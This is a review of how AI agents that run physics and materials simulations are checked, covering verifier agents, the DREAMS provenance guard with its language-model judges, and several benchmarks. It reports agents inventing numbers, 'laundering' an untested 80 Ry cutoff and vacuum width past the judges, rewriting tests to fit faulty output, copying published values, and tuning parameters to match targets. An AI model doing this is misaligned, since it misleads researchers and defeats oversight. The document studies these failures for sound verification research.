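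Taverniers and colleagues also planted seven defects in a simulation and switched off the checks on its input. Five crashed the run or failed a physics check, but two passed. One of these gave the rock a negative density, and the density check covered only the fluid. The other made the sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock below it, which had little effect on the checked results within the simulated time. Input checks can catch both defects before the simulation starts by testing whether each value is physically possible and matches the request.

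Testing a limiting case, a version of the problem with a known answer, can expose a wrong result that looks plausible. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience in the field used Claude and GPT to simulate graphene growing on copper from methane gas. Both models first chose a transport equation that is wrong for a gas that expands as it heats up. In one version, the methane fell to 27 percent of its starting level, which looked just like the reaction using it up. In the limiting case with the reaction switched off, the methane level should be nearly uniform, so any large drop must be an error.

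However, a limiting case tests only the quantities that affect its answer. In the same project, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage was whether the gas moved twice as fast in the middle of the tube as at the inlet. That ratio doesn't depend on the inlet speed, so the check missed the error, which remained for another 13 prompts.

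### Agreement with an independent method

The strongest check is a second method that shares few assumptions with the first, such as an exact formula or a different algorithm. Taverniers and colleagues compared their simulator with a known solution for how wet ground settles under a load, and found that the largest errors were about 0.3 percent for pressure and 1.1 percent for displacement. This is good evidence that the simulator handles this kind of problem correctly, but not that an agent has set up a different problem correctly.

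Disagreement with a reference result is harder to interpret because either result could be wrong. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's input for a standard carbon-storage problem and compared seven quantities with the official published results. One agreed to within 1.6 percent, while the other six differed by 50 to 168 percent. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the problem is in the rerun, the way the quantities were extracted or the published data.

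Two methods can also agree because they share a mistake. Two DFT programs that both use PBE, for example, will agree on the wrong binding site for carbon monoxide on platinum.

### Two agents that try to refute results

Some systems give the job of finding errors to a separate agent. One is PhysVEC, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*. Its first agent reads a published article and writes a script to reproduce one of the figures. A programming verifier then tests each part of the script separately and in combination. When the script runs, a scientific verifier looks for errors in the physics in three ways:

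- It compares the script with a rubric that lists the physical system, the method and the important parameters.
- It changes the script to cases with known answers, such as systems small enough to solve exactly, and checks the results.
- It refines the numerical settings until the answer stops changing.

Deng and colleagues tested PhysVEC on QMP-Bench, a set of 100 tasks from 21 articles about interacting quantum particles. Twenty-six of the tasks use DFT. With four models from 2025, a simple agent that ran and repaired its own scripts generally got fewer than half of them to run. Access to software manuals rarely raised the share above three-quarters. With the programming verifier, every script ran for most combinations of model and task type.

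Scripts that ran could still contain the wrong physics. In a task about electrons moving along two linked chains, one simple agent used the wrong number of electrons and another incorrectly set up how the electrons move between sites. The scientific verifier is meant to catch such errors, but Deng and colleagues tested it on only five tasks, none of which used DFT. PhysVEC completed more of these tasks than the simple agents did with each of the four models.

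People wrote the rubrics and chose the known answers, which may explain much of this success. In Deng and colleagues' most detailed example, which models electrons in a bowl-shaped trap, the rubric exposed a wrong trap depth and a missing scale factor. After the agent fixed these, the six tests with known answers revealed no further errors. The simple agents had no rubric, and someone would have to write one for a new problem.

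AutoMOOSE has an agent called the Skeptic, which applies a fixed set of tests to each finished run. For grain growth, the number of grains N must start at the requested value, never rise, and follow the law

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

with a positive k and an R² of at least 0.90. For an iron–chromium alloy that separates into two phases, the total amount of chromium must stay constant to one part in 100,000, the free energy must fall, and the compositions must approach their known equilibrium values.

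AutoMOOSE produced valid inputs for all 25 grain-growth tasks in its benchmark. Nineteen simulations finished, and the Skeptic accepted 15. Manna and colleagues note that these are the same 15 that passed the benchmark's criteria. But that agreement is not independent evidence, because the benchmark uses the same growth law and threshold as the Skeptic.

The four finished runs that the Skeptic rejected fell just short of the required R². They may have been good simulations with too few grains to give a smooth curve. Runs from human-written inputs in the same study had an R² of 0.75 at 450 K and 0.80 at 600 K, so the Skeptic would have rejected those too.

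The tests can also miss real errors. In four tasks, a fault in AutoMOOSE's input generator replaced the properties of copper with placeholder values, which made the grain boundaries orders of magnitude too mobile. These runs failed because they didn't finish, but three of the four still satisfied the growth law, which holds for any positive k. To catch this kind of error, the Skeptic would have to compare k with the value expected for copper.

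### Agents checking their own work

People chose the Skeptic's tests in advance. Agents that have to judge their own results often do worse. In Chiang and He's project, Claude wrote the part of the model that describes how graphene covers the copper. Growth should slow as free space runs out, so the deposition rate needs a factor of 1 − θ, where θ is the covered fraction. Claude left this factor out of its first version and explained the odd results with an argument about the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast gas arrives.

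A later version included the factor but inverted the formula for gas density. Coverage reached 98.5 percent within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The mass balance was nearly perfect, and coverage stayed between 0 and 1, as it should. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it with the same argument, then with a more detailed version, and then with a different framing that reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the density error, along with several others, only by auditing the model by hand.

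A short calculation would also have exposed the problem. Coverage changes at the rate

dθ/dt = R_dep(1 − θ) − R_etch θ

where R_dep is the rate of deposition and R_etch the rate at which hydrogen removes graphene. Setting this to zero gives a final coverage of R_dep/(R_dep + R_etch), which is 95 percent for the intended rates. The result of 98.5 percent was therefore too high as well as too fast.

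This is one project by one researcher, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, provide numbers from a larger test. Agents running on six models wrote programs for finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces to compute how it deforms or vibrates. The agents could run and test their code before submitting it. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249, or 27 percent, failed independent tests. Language-model judges then examined how the agents had checked those 249 programs, and often found more than one fault:

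- In 73.1 percent, the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes.
- In 70.3 percent, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have.
- In 28.5 percent, the test contained the same mistake as the program.
- In 12.0 percent, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the wrong answer. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output.

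These percentages describe only failed programs, and the same weak checks may be common in correct ones. The judges also disagreed about at least one fault in 145 of the 249 cases, and another model settled those disagreements.

Hamdi and colleagues also had a second agent do the testing, working from the task description without seeing the source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them, the estimated chance that three attempts would all be correct was 88.8 percent. Working alone, Astra reached 68.8 percent and Fable 79.4 percent, but they had to write each program in one go without running it. Some of the gain may come from being able to run the code.

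Newer models are much better at finding errors in other people's code. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave two models working and broken programs for textbook equations. Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected a broken program for the wrong reason, and even with extended reasoning, 31 percent of its explanations missed every real defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93 percent of the programs correctly by reading them alone, and whenever it rejected a broken one, it identified at least one faulty line. However, the defects were fairly conspicuous, causing effects such as runaway growth or false oscillations.

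### Which findings apply to DFT

Most of this evidence comes from continuum simulation, and not all of it applies to DFT. A DFT program has its main equations built in, so an agent can't leave out the kinetic energy by accident, and MooseBench's 40 percent is not an estimate of the error rate in DFT. The closest equivalent is failing to switch on physics that a material needs, a mistake that even the best model in Hu and colleagues' benchmark often made. Such a calculation can finish normally with a wrong result, as AutoDFT's first run on nickel oxide did.

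Conservation laws are more useful for checking molecular dynamics than DFT. In molecular dynamics, a drifting total energy can reveal a time step that is too long, whereas a DFT program holds the number of electrons constant throughout. Limiting cases and symmetry work well as checks for both methods. The adsorption energy should approach zero as the molecule moves far from the surface, and two sites that are equivalent by symmetry should give the same energy. A DFT calculation can also settle into the wrong magnetic state, so one can start it from several magnetic arrangements and keep the result with the lowest energy, provided all the runs use the same functional and settings.

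Simulating the wrong crystal surface is the same kind of setup error as injecting gas at the wrong rate. In both cases, the physics may be correct, but the simulated problem is not the one requested. Comparing the input with the request takes almost no computing time and can be done before a computationally demanding DFT run starts.

The weaknesses in self-checking probably apply here too, because they come from how models choose and interpret tests. An agent that misunderstands which reference energy to subtract is likely to make the same mistake in its check. Even comparing the final number with a trusted value can miss errors, because they can cancel, as they partly did when DREAMS ran without its guard.

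## Tracing every reported number to its source

Errors can cancel in a final number, so the guard in DREAMS checks the provenance of each value the agents obtained, meaning the record of which operations and inputs produced it. Wang and colleagues describe the guard in the August 2026 revision of their paper, a year after the first version.

The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a web page about the project, lists failures in an early version that had no guard. Agents reported final results that no calculation had produced and made up inputs for later steps. They also did arithmetic themselves instead of calling a tool, reported success when a tool had returned a refusal, and reused results that were no longer valid.

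### The registry

Whenever a tool finishes, software stores the result in a registry under an eight-character identifier. The registry is append-only, so agents can't change or delete entries. Each entry contains the result, the name of the tool, every argument the agent supplied, a reason for each, and a sentence or two on which study the call belongs to. It also lists the earlier entries that the arguments came from.

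To reuse a sensitive value, an agent has to supply the value and the identifier of its source. If a cutoff test returns 95 Ry, for example, the agent passes 95 to the next tool with the test's identifier. It can also cite an input of an earlier call, which is useful when two calculations have to share a setting. Ordinary software then looks up the cited entry and checks that the two values are equal, so an agent that has made up a number has no matching entry to cite.

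People decide which settings count as sensitive. The tools have source fields for the cutoff, k-point spacing, slab thickness, number of fixed layers, vacuum width and adsorption site. They have no source field for the smearing width, so a written reason is enough for that setting.

Two more tools let this system trace numbers that don't come straight from a calculation. One extracts a number from the output of an earlier call. The agent must supply the passage that contains the number, and software checks that the number appears there. The other does arithmetic. The agent supplies the inputs, each with its source, and a formula in which x0 stands for the first input, x1 for the second and so on. The formula for an adsorption energy would be x0 − x1 − x2.

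### Judges for one setting and for several

A reported number can match a value from an inappropriate source. For example, if a k-point test and an unrelated test returned the same number, either test's identifier would match. The guard therefore also uses judges, which are language models that assess another agent's action.

Before a guarded tool runs, the first judge examines each argument separately. It reads the purpose of the call, the reason for the value and the tool's documentation. It then applies one of five rules, depending on whether the setting is sensitive, where its value came from and whether the agent is varying it on purpose. A cutoff of 40 Ry is acceptable as the lowest point of a convergence test, which needs some coarse values to establish a trend, but in a final calculation it fails unless a test supports it. The judge rejects "standard value" as a reason in both cases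 under these rules.

When a tool combines several calculations, a second judge examines its arguments together. In a convergence test, the reference must be the finest calculation in the set, and two points are too few to show a trend. For an adsorption energy, all three calculations must use the same settings.

Each judge must write its reasoning before it gives a verdict of pass, warning or fail. If the verdict is fail, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reasoning. If it is a warning, the tool runs and software stores the concern with the result.

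Early versions of the first judge raised false alarms because their input did not include the tools' documentation. For example, they flagged cases where the reference calculation also appeared in the list of candidates, which the selection tool requires. The judges now receive the documentation. The checks also caught mistakes by the developers, such as a reference to an input file instead of the output file.

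### Walking back from a claim

The agents report their findings as a list of claims, each with a value and the identifier of the entry it came from. The supervisor names the required quantities in advance, so a worker can't omit an inconvenient one unnoticed. Software compares each claimed value with its entry, and a judge checks that the entry is the right kind of source for the claim.

Every entry lists its own sources, so the entries form a graph that connects the claim to all the calculations behind it. The judge then works backwards through the links, applying the rules for single arguments to every setting along the way. It can find faults that the earlier checks missed because they covered only one call at a time. A person would struggle to do the same. Wang and colleagues describe even the lithium graph as at the limit of what people can practically review, and the platinum study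 has hundreds of registered calls.

### How 80 Ry nearly became a result

The first cutoff test in the platinum study, which went up to 80 Ry, produced no recommendation. The selection tool compares every calculation with the one at the highest cutoff and recommends the lowest cutoff whose result is close enough. In this test, no cutoff below 80 Ry met that criterion.

The plan, however, required a report stating the optimal cutoff. An agent entered 80 into the arithmetic tool with the formula x0, which returns the first input unchanged. The judge rejected this call and the agent's second attempt, which used x0 × 1.0.

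Wang and colleagues call this value laundering. An earlier calculation had used a cutoff of 80 Ry, so the number had a real source. Passing it through a formula would have created a new entry that recorded 80 as a computed result. Later steps could then have cited this entry as if a test had selected the value. Every link in the record would have been accurate, but nothing in it would have shown that 80 Ry was high enough. During development, an agent had already got a value into the record this way, using the formula x + 0.

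Ordinary code could catch formulas as simple as these. A formula like (x0 + x1)/2, which averages two real cutoffs of 70 and 90 Ry into a meaningless 80, would be harder to catch with code. The judge therefore has instructions to reject any formula that only restates an input or that combines unrelated quantities, such as an energy and a lattice spacing.

The agent had to report a number and the proper tool hadn't supplied one, so it need not have been trying to deceive anyone. Blocking one shortcut may lead an agent to another, so the feedback after a failed check also prohibits citing a different entry that happens to contain the right number, or silently dropping the quantity from the report.

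The supervisor postponed the cutoff report and kept 80 Ry as a provisional value for the next tests. After the report judge warned it, the supervisor added the second cutoff test, which gave 95 Ry. The final answer might have been almost the same with 80 Ry, since most of the error would have cancelled between the two sites, but the first test couldn't show that.

### Repairs and a warning that the supervisor overrode

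The convergence agent, which diagnoses failed runs, has no table of standard fixes and relies on what its base model learned in training. In the benchmark runs, it suggested lowering the fraction of new density mixed in at each step from 0.7 to 0.3, because charge was sloshing, and using a mixing scheme better suited to difficult cases. For a run that had stopped at 200 iterations while still making progress, it suggested allowing 300.

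Unlike these changes, some of the agent's other suggestions can affect the answer. Widening the smearing to 0.03 Ry changes the energy slightly. Loosening the self-consistency threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ Ry allows an error of roughly 0.1 meV, which hardly matters when the gap between the sites is 108 meV. The agent also suggested letting the program continue when a step hadn't converged, which is often fine partway through relaxing a structure, but the last step has to converge. The claim in the tool's documentation that its suggestions never lower the accuracy of the study seems too strong.

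The agents' prompts require them to make any repair in every file of the set and rerun them all, so that comparisons stay valid. The supervisor overrode a judge's warning, related to this rule, about the test of how many slab layers to hold fixed.

Overriding such a warning can be reasonable. Runs that differ only in their mixing or iteration limit should still converge to the same energy, so the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Overriding the warning would be a mistake if the runs differed in smearing. The supervisor, which runs on an older model than the judge, makes the decision, so a warning protects a study only if the supervisor acts on it.

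### The untested vacuum

The first final report failed because the agents had not tested the vacuum width. They had cited an input of an earlier calculation as the source for the width, and the judge for single arguments had accepted the citation. The report judge followed the link further back and found no test of the width there either.

Under the judges' rules, this is another form of laundering. As with the 80 Ry cutoff, an untested value seemed to have support because it had a real source, but here the agents used a citation instead of a formula. The two judges disagreed here because they saw different amounts of the record, and the report judge's verdict takes precedence.

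For a single study, an extra convergence test and a second round of production calculations are a lot of work to confirm a setting that was already good enough. Wang and colleagues argue that the test makes more sense in a campaign of thousands of calculations, where too narrow a vacuum would affect every result and too wide a one would waste time in every run. This seems right if the materials are similar enough to share the setting.

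### Why the unguarded answer was nearly right

About 5 of the 26 essential steps failed without the guard, mostly tests of the slab and the vacuum.

In one unguarded run with the LDA functional, three of the four calculations for these tests didn't converge: the slabs with four and eight layers and the one with a 12 Å vacuum. The agent called the only remaining configuration, six layers with an 8 Å vacuum, "reasonable" and carried on, although it had nothing to compare it with.

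In a run with PBE, the agent repaired the failed calculations but then compared the total energies of slabs with different numbers of atoms. An eight-layer slab has twice as many platinum atoms as a four-layer one, so its total energy is about twice as large however well the calculations have converged. The agent should have computed and compared the adsorption energies for each thickness. Instead it chose six layers, which it hadn't tested, as a "compromise" between four and eight. It also chose a 10 Å vacuum after testing only 8 and 12 Å.

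The study's final result is the energy difference between two sites, so errors from a poor slab can cancel in the same way as those from a low cutoff. If the errors shift the energies of the two sites by 50 and 49 meV, for example, the difference is off by only 1 meV. An adsorption energy compares a slab that holds a molecule with a bare one, so the two errors are less alike and cancel less. The same settings could therefore have given a wrong result in a study that needed the adsorption energy itself.

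Cancellation may not be the only reason. The unguarded agent chose a 10 Å vacuum on little evidence, but the guarded team later tested and adopted the same width, so at least one of the unguarded agent's guesses was good.

The final answers were off by about 0.2 meV without the guard and 0.1 meV with it, while repeated runs varied by about 1 meV. The guard therefore made no measurable difference to the accuracy of this answer. It did provide evidence that the settings were adequate, which matters more when there is no expert result to compare with.

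### Who decided that a step had succeeded

A step counts as a success if an agent carries it out correctly and the result is valid for the rest of the study. Applying that definition requires judgement, and Wang and colleagues don't say who applied it or report a second scorer.

The researchers' list of essential steps also seems to have changed. On an earlier project page, Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 100 percent for DREAMS without its guard, 57 percent for ChemGraph and 29 percent for MDCrow. In the revised paper, the rates are 81, 46 and 23 percent. Each new rate is the old one multiplied by 21/26, within rounding, and the errors in the final answers are unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the researchers added five steps to the list, none of which these systems had completed, and rescored the same runs.

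A longer list of essential tests is defensible, because a study that never establishes how thick its slab must be has a gap. But the 19-point difference between the guarded and unguarded systems then depends heavily on which tests count as essential, and the guard is designed to enforce tests of this kind.

There were also few runs, and all of them studied the same molecule on the same metal. If three runs out of three are flawless, the true rate of flawless runs could still be as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

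### The cost of checking

Input tokens increased roughly thirteenfold, partly because the judges assess each argument separately, with the rules and documentation in every prompt. The agents also have to look up identifiers, redo rejected calls and run extra tests. The University of Michigan page breaks down one run, in which the judge used about 516,000 of 5.0 million tokens, roughly a tenth. If that run is typical, reducing the judges' token use alone wouldn't lower the total much.

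Users can switch off individual layers of the guard, but the published comparison covers only the full guard and no guard at all, so it doesn't show which layers are worth running. Matching values to sources needs no language model, should take little compute, and is enough on its own to stop invented numbers. The guard needed a judge to catch the laundering of 80 Ry and the citation of an untested vacuum, which matching would have missed.

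### The test with 145 scenarios

The researchers prepared 145 scenarios, based on records from real runs, to measure how reliable the judges are. According to the University of Michigan page, 62 are legitimate and should pass, while 83 contain a planted defect. The defects include a source of the wrong kind, a bare slab where the calculation needs one with a molecule, and a laundered value. The flawed scenarios are otherwise as detailed and well argued as the legitimate ones, so a judge can't spot them by careless wording.

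Five Claude models each judged every scenario three times, and the majority verdict counted. Each model made between 4 and 17 errors. Opus 4.8, the model that DREAMS uses, approved 5 flawed scenarios and objected to 2 legitimate ones. In the slightly earlier results on the project page, Fable 5 approved 3 flawed scenarios and objected to 1 legitimate one. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter, approving only 1 flawed scenario but objecting to 10 legitimate ones.

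These results are good, but they probably overstate how well the judges would do on new cases, because the researchers tuned the rules on the same scenarios and describe no separate set held back for a final test. They kept a change in wording only if it fixed the cases it was meant for without spoiling others, and only if it worked for every model.

They also read each disagreement between a judge and the intended verdict by hand, and often decided that the scenario was faulty. Careful researchers should correct faulty scenarios, but correcting only those where the judge disagreed tends to raise the judge's score, because nobody looks as closely at scenarios where a faulty label matches a faulty verdict.

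The scoring is lenient because it counts a warning as catching a defect. In a real study, a warning lets the tool run, and the platinum supervisor overrode one. The share of defects that the judges would have blocked therefore cannot be higher than the share counted as caught. The majority of three verdicts is also likely to be somewhat more reliable than a single verdict.

All five judges come from Anthropic, as do the models that run the agents, and Anthropic's AI for Science programme helped fund the work. Related models may share blind spots, so the flaw that led an agent to give a bad reason could also lead a judge to accept it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test judges from other developers. Testing a few of those judges on the 145 scenarios would be easy, though a better test would use new scenarios written by people who hadn't worked on the rules.

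### The 27 crystals

DREAMS also computed the spacing of atoms in the 27 elemental crystals of Sol27LC, a standard set that includes metals such as iron and gold, as well as carbon, silicon, germanium and tin in the diamond structure. For each crystal, the agents first tested the cutoff and the k-point grid.

The results differ from human experts' PBE values by 0.53 percent on average. The four diamond-structure crystals have the largest average difference, about 1 percent, and tin is furthest off at 1.58 percent. The agreement is good, although a spacing is easier to get right than the energy difference on platinum. All 27 values are identical to those in the July 2025 version, which had no guard, so they are not evidence that the guard helps.

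Oddly, for 24 of the 27 crystals in the table, the agents' value lies between the experts' value and the experimental one. For tin, for example, the experts got 6.658 Å and the agents got 6.553 Å, while the experimental value is 6.474 Å. The aim was to find what PBE predicts, so being closer to experiment is not an advantage here.

One possible cause is the starting spacing. In the published records for lithium and copper, the agents began with the experimental spacing and computed energies for cells slightly larger and smaller. A fit to so few points might bias the result towards the middle of the range. Different descriptions of the atomic cores could also shift the results. The table can't separate the two effects, but repeating the calculations for a few crystals from several starting spacings would.

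The guard might not catch such a bias. The tool that builds a crystal requires a reason for the starting spacing but not a source, since the starting value isn't supposed to affect the result. Wang and colleagues also note that their records establish that the reported values come from calculations the agents actually ran, but not that the model's choices were unaffected by what it remembered from training.

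### Traceable but still wrong

The guard checks that the agents ran the operations they reported, that the numbers match their sources and that the settings have a sensible justification. Wang and colleagues state that this doesn't establish physical correctness. In the platinum study, a result can pass all three checks and still disagree with experiment, because PBE favours the wrong site.

If a result is surprising, the supervisor can call a debugging tool, which follows the same graph and ranks settings that might explain the result. The agents then change one setting at a time and rerun the calculation. This is a sensible way to look for a fault, but it starts only when a result conflicts with what the supervisor expects, so it may miss a wrong value for an unfamiliar material.

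The guard also depends on the list of sensitive settings, which it can't extend by itself. Experts wrote the list for the kinds of calculation that the tools support, and a new kind would need its own list. If a technical fault stops a judge from working, the guard lets the call go ahead, which keeps a long study from stalling. Someone who relies on the final report would then need to know which checks didn't run.

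## Tests on tasks from published studies

Wang and colleagues tested DREAMS on problems they had picked themselves. Two benchmarks from 2026, AutoMat and CompMat-Bench, instead take their problems from published studies in computational materials science. The best agent in AutoMat reproduced 53 percent of the claims, while the best in CompMat-Bench passed 98 percent of the tasks. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks leave very different amounts of the research to the agent.

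### Reproducing a claim in AutoMat

Huang and colleagues took AutoMat's 85 claims from 10 papers. A typical claim is a number that supports one of a paper's main conclusions, such as the energy needed to form a particular defect in a crystal. The agent gets the claim, the paper and any supporting files, then has up to 72 hours and 96 processor cores to reproduce the result and write a report. The agent can't see the grading instructions, which draw on information from the papers' authors.

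For 33 of the claims, the agent has to work out the procedure from the paper, with a few example files at most. For another 41, it also gets essential code, data or trained models. The last 11 come with finished simulation output, which the agent only has to analyse and interpret.

AutoMat's language-model grader scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 53 percent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the lowest, at 23.5 percent with GPT-5.4. The orchestrated agent's rate was in between, and it didn't beat Claude Code when both used the same model.

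When agents had code or data, they reproduced 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the system. With finished output, they reproduced 33 to 50 percent. When they had to work from the paper, they reproduced 0 to 10 percent, according to Huang and colleagues' project page, with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.6. The rates for each type of claim seem to come from only part of the 85 claims, so they don't average to exactly 53 percent.

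Agents had more trouble reproducing the papers than understanding them. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 could read all the material but not run anything. It scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims, but for 28 of the 85 it scored poorly on the method and parameters despite understanding the claim well. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, found a similar gap when agents tried to reproduce 30 physics papers from the text alone. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the method but 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced a single paper.

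Harsh grading doesn't explain AutoMat's low scores. Experts who wrote the original studies scored 40 of the runs without seeing the grader's marks. The grader's scores were a third of a point lower on average, but most of the disagreement was over how severe the failures were. The experts would have passed 15 of the 40 runs, and the grader passed 13.

### How the reproductions failed

The most common failure was an incomplete procedure, which affected 41 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the system. An agent might skip relaxing a structure or check only some of the required cases. In 19 to 32 percent of runs, the agent departed from the required method, and in 14 to 40 percent it ran into crashes, memory limits or time limits.

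Two rarer failures are more worrying because they can produce a convincing report. In 7 to 21 percent of runs, agents declared success despite large errors or failed calculations. In 5 to 22 percent, they copied values from the paper or tuned parameters until the result matched. All these percentages are approximate because the grader and the experts chose exactly the same labels for just under half of the 73 runs they both labelled.

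In one incomplete attempt, the agent had to follow an extra bromine ion moving through a crystal of caesium lead bromide. The supplied input files described a crystal with a missing ion instead, so they contained 159 atoms rather than 161. The agent identified the mismatch but stopped after less than nine minutes without building the structures it needed.

Another agent had to confirm that a machine-learning model predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 within a given temperature range. The agent didn't know which of the model's 35 inputs was the temperature. It picked the wrong one, tried several ranges and kept the range that brought the accuracy closest to 0.89. Its result, 0.8894, is very close to the target but comes from the wrong set of alloys. The grader gave the attempt a 4, so it counts as one of AutoMat's successes.

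### CompMat-Bench and the magnons of chromium nitride

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks drawn from 15 recent studies. The researchers broke each study into steps and reproduced 65 of the steps themselves. They ran the long simulations once, in advance, because repeating them for every agent would make the benchmark slow and expensive. When a step needs a supercomputer, the agent either writes the input files or analyses output the researchers have already produced. It runs the lighter steps itself. Of the 94 tasks, 30 involve preparing input, 29 involve analysing output, and 35 involve both running a calculation and analysing the results.

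Fixed rules, rather than a language-model judge, grade the answers. The median task has 12 checks, and the agent must pass all of them. Most checks accept a range of answers. For example, a plane-wave cutoff only has to be high enough, and a computed value usually has to be within 10 percent of the researchers' value.

One group of tasks comes from a study of chromium nitride by Seo-Jin Kim and colleagues. Chromium nitride is an antiferromagnet, which means its chromium atoms act as tiny magnets, or spins, that point in opposite directions and cancel out. If one spin tilts, its neighbours respond, and the disturbance travels through the crystal as a wave. A magnon is the smallest unit of this wave.

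In the first task, the agent writes input files for three programs. VASP computes the electron states with DFT, and Wannier90 rewrites those states as functions centred on individual atoms. TB2J then uses these functions to calculate exchange constants, which measure how strongly two spins prefer to point the same way or opposite ways. Grading consists of 29 checks on the input files, which are not run.

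In the second task, the agent receives the output of the researchers' own DFT run and derives four exchange constants from it. In the third, it starts from the researchers' results for both earlier stages and calculates the magnon energies. The energy of the spins is

E = −Σ J_ij S_i · S_j

where J_ij is the exchange constant for spins i and j, and the sum covers all pairs. The full prompt names the two steps of the standard solution. The Holstein–Primakoff expansion describes small tilts of the spins as packets of energy and keeps only the leading terms. In an antiferromagnet, these terms couple the spins that point up with those that point down. The Bogoliubov diagonalisation then finds the combinations that travel independently. For the simplest antiferromagnet, with two opposite spins per cell, the result is

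ħω = √(A² − B²)

where A is the energy needed to tilt one spin while the others stay fixed, and B is the coupling between opposite spins, which depends on the wavelength. Chromium nitride has more spins per cell and therefore several magnon energies at each wavelength. The agent has to report the gap between two of them at the zone boundary, the edge of the range of distinct wavevectors. The reference value is 6.13 meV, so anything from about 5.5 to 6.7 meV passes.

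### Longer tasks and fewer instructions

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of guidance in the prompt and the length of the task. The reduced prompt omits guidance on the method but keeps the goal, the inputs and the required output. In the chromium nitride example, it no longer mentions the expansion or the diagonalisation. In the longer tasks, called workflows, the agent completes three or four connected stages and runs every simulation itself, with a limit of five hours. Each agent attempted each of the eight workflows three times at each level of guidance.

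The table gives the percentage of runs that passed. The single-task columns cover the 52 tasks for which the two prompts differ.

| Base model | Single tasks, full guidance | Single tasks, reduced | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 88 | 92 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 | 83 | 79 | 54 |
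| GLM-5.3 | 65 | 60 | 67 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62 | 60 | 54 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 54 | 42 | 50 |

Neither a workflow nor reduced guidance does much harm alone to the strongest models. With both, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each lost three of 24 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost much more from the combination than from either change alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested two more models, but only on single tasks with full guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 tasks (97.9 percent). Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest score of all nine models, 62.8 percent, because it did not finish 34 tasks within the one-hour limit. It passed 86 of the 94 when given two and a half hours for those tasks, so its low score reflects slowness more than lack of ability.

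### Warnings that the agents ignored

Across all seven models, 102 workflow runs failed. In 60 of them the agent made a scientific error, such as a wrong physical choice or a sign error in a formula, and 37 ran out of time.

Zhang and colleagues examined 15 failed runs of the chromium nitride workflow. In nine, the agent had chosen unsuitable settings for Wannier90. The functions this program produces should stay close to the atoms, and their spread in successful runs was 25 to 28 Å². In the nine failed runs, either the spread reached 105 to 215 Å² or part of the procedure didn't converge. These problems were visible in Wannier90's output, but the agents still calculated exchange constants, some with errors of up to 116 percent.

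These runs used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed this workflow every time with full guidance, but they may have chosen good settings from the start, so it is unknown whether they would detect a bad spread. A simple rule could stop the workflow when the spread is too large, but an expert would have to think of adding it.

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. In one task, three models had to write LAMMPS input for two stacked layers with six atom types. One line needs an element name for every type, but the manual's example has only two, and all three models wrote two names. In another task, all three left out the correction for the van der Waals attraction between two layers. Even a judge from a different developer might miss errors like these.

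### Why the scores differ so much

AutoMat's models date from early 2026, while those in CompMat-Bench came out between July and November. No model appears in both, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from better models.

Better models can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the same ones do badly on other research tasks. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. The agent gets the kind of instructions a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and must find a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every essential requirement set by the task's author. The table compares the percentage of runs that passed.

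| Base model | CompMat-Bench, all single tasks with full guidance | FrontierPhysics, numbers right | FrontierPhysics, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.8 | 33.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.7 | 31.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |

The best model in FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4 percent of its runs. The comparison isn't controlled, since the FrontierPhysics projects cover many areas of physics and the agents used different scaffolds. Physicists who checked 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra by hand also found nine that the graders had wrongly failed, which raised its score from 14.9 to 20.2 percent. Grading errors on that scale can't explain a drop from 90 to 7 percent. The physicists judged that insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48 percent of Astra's failures. In a typical case, an agent tested its result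 with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

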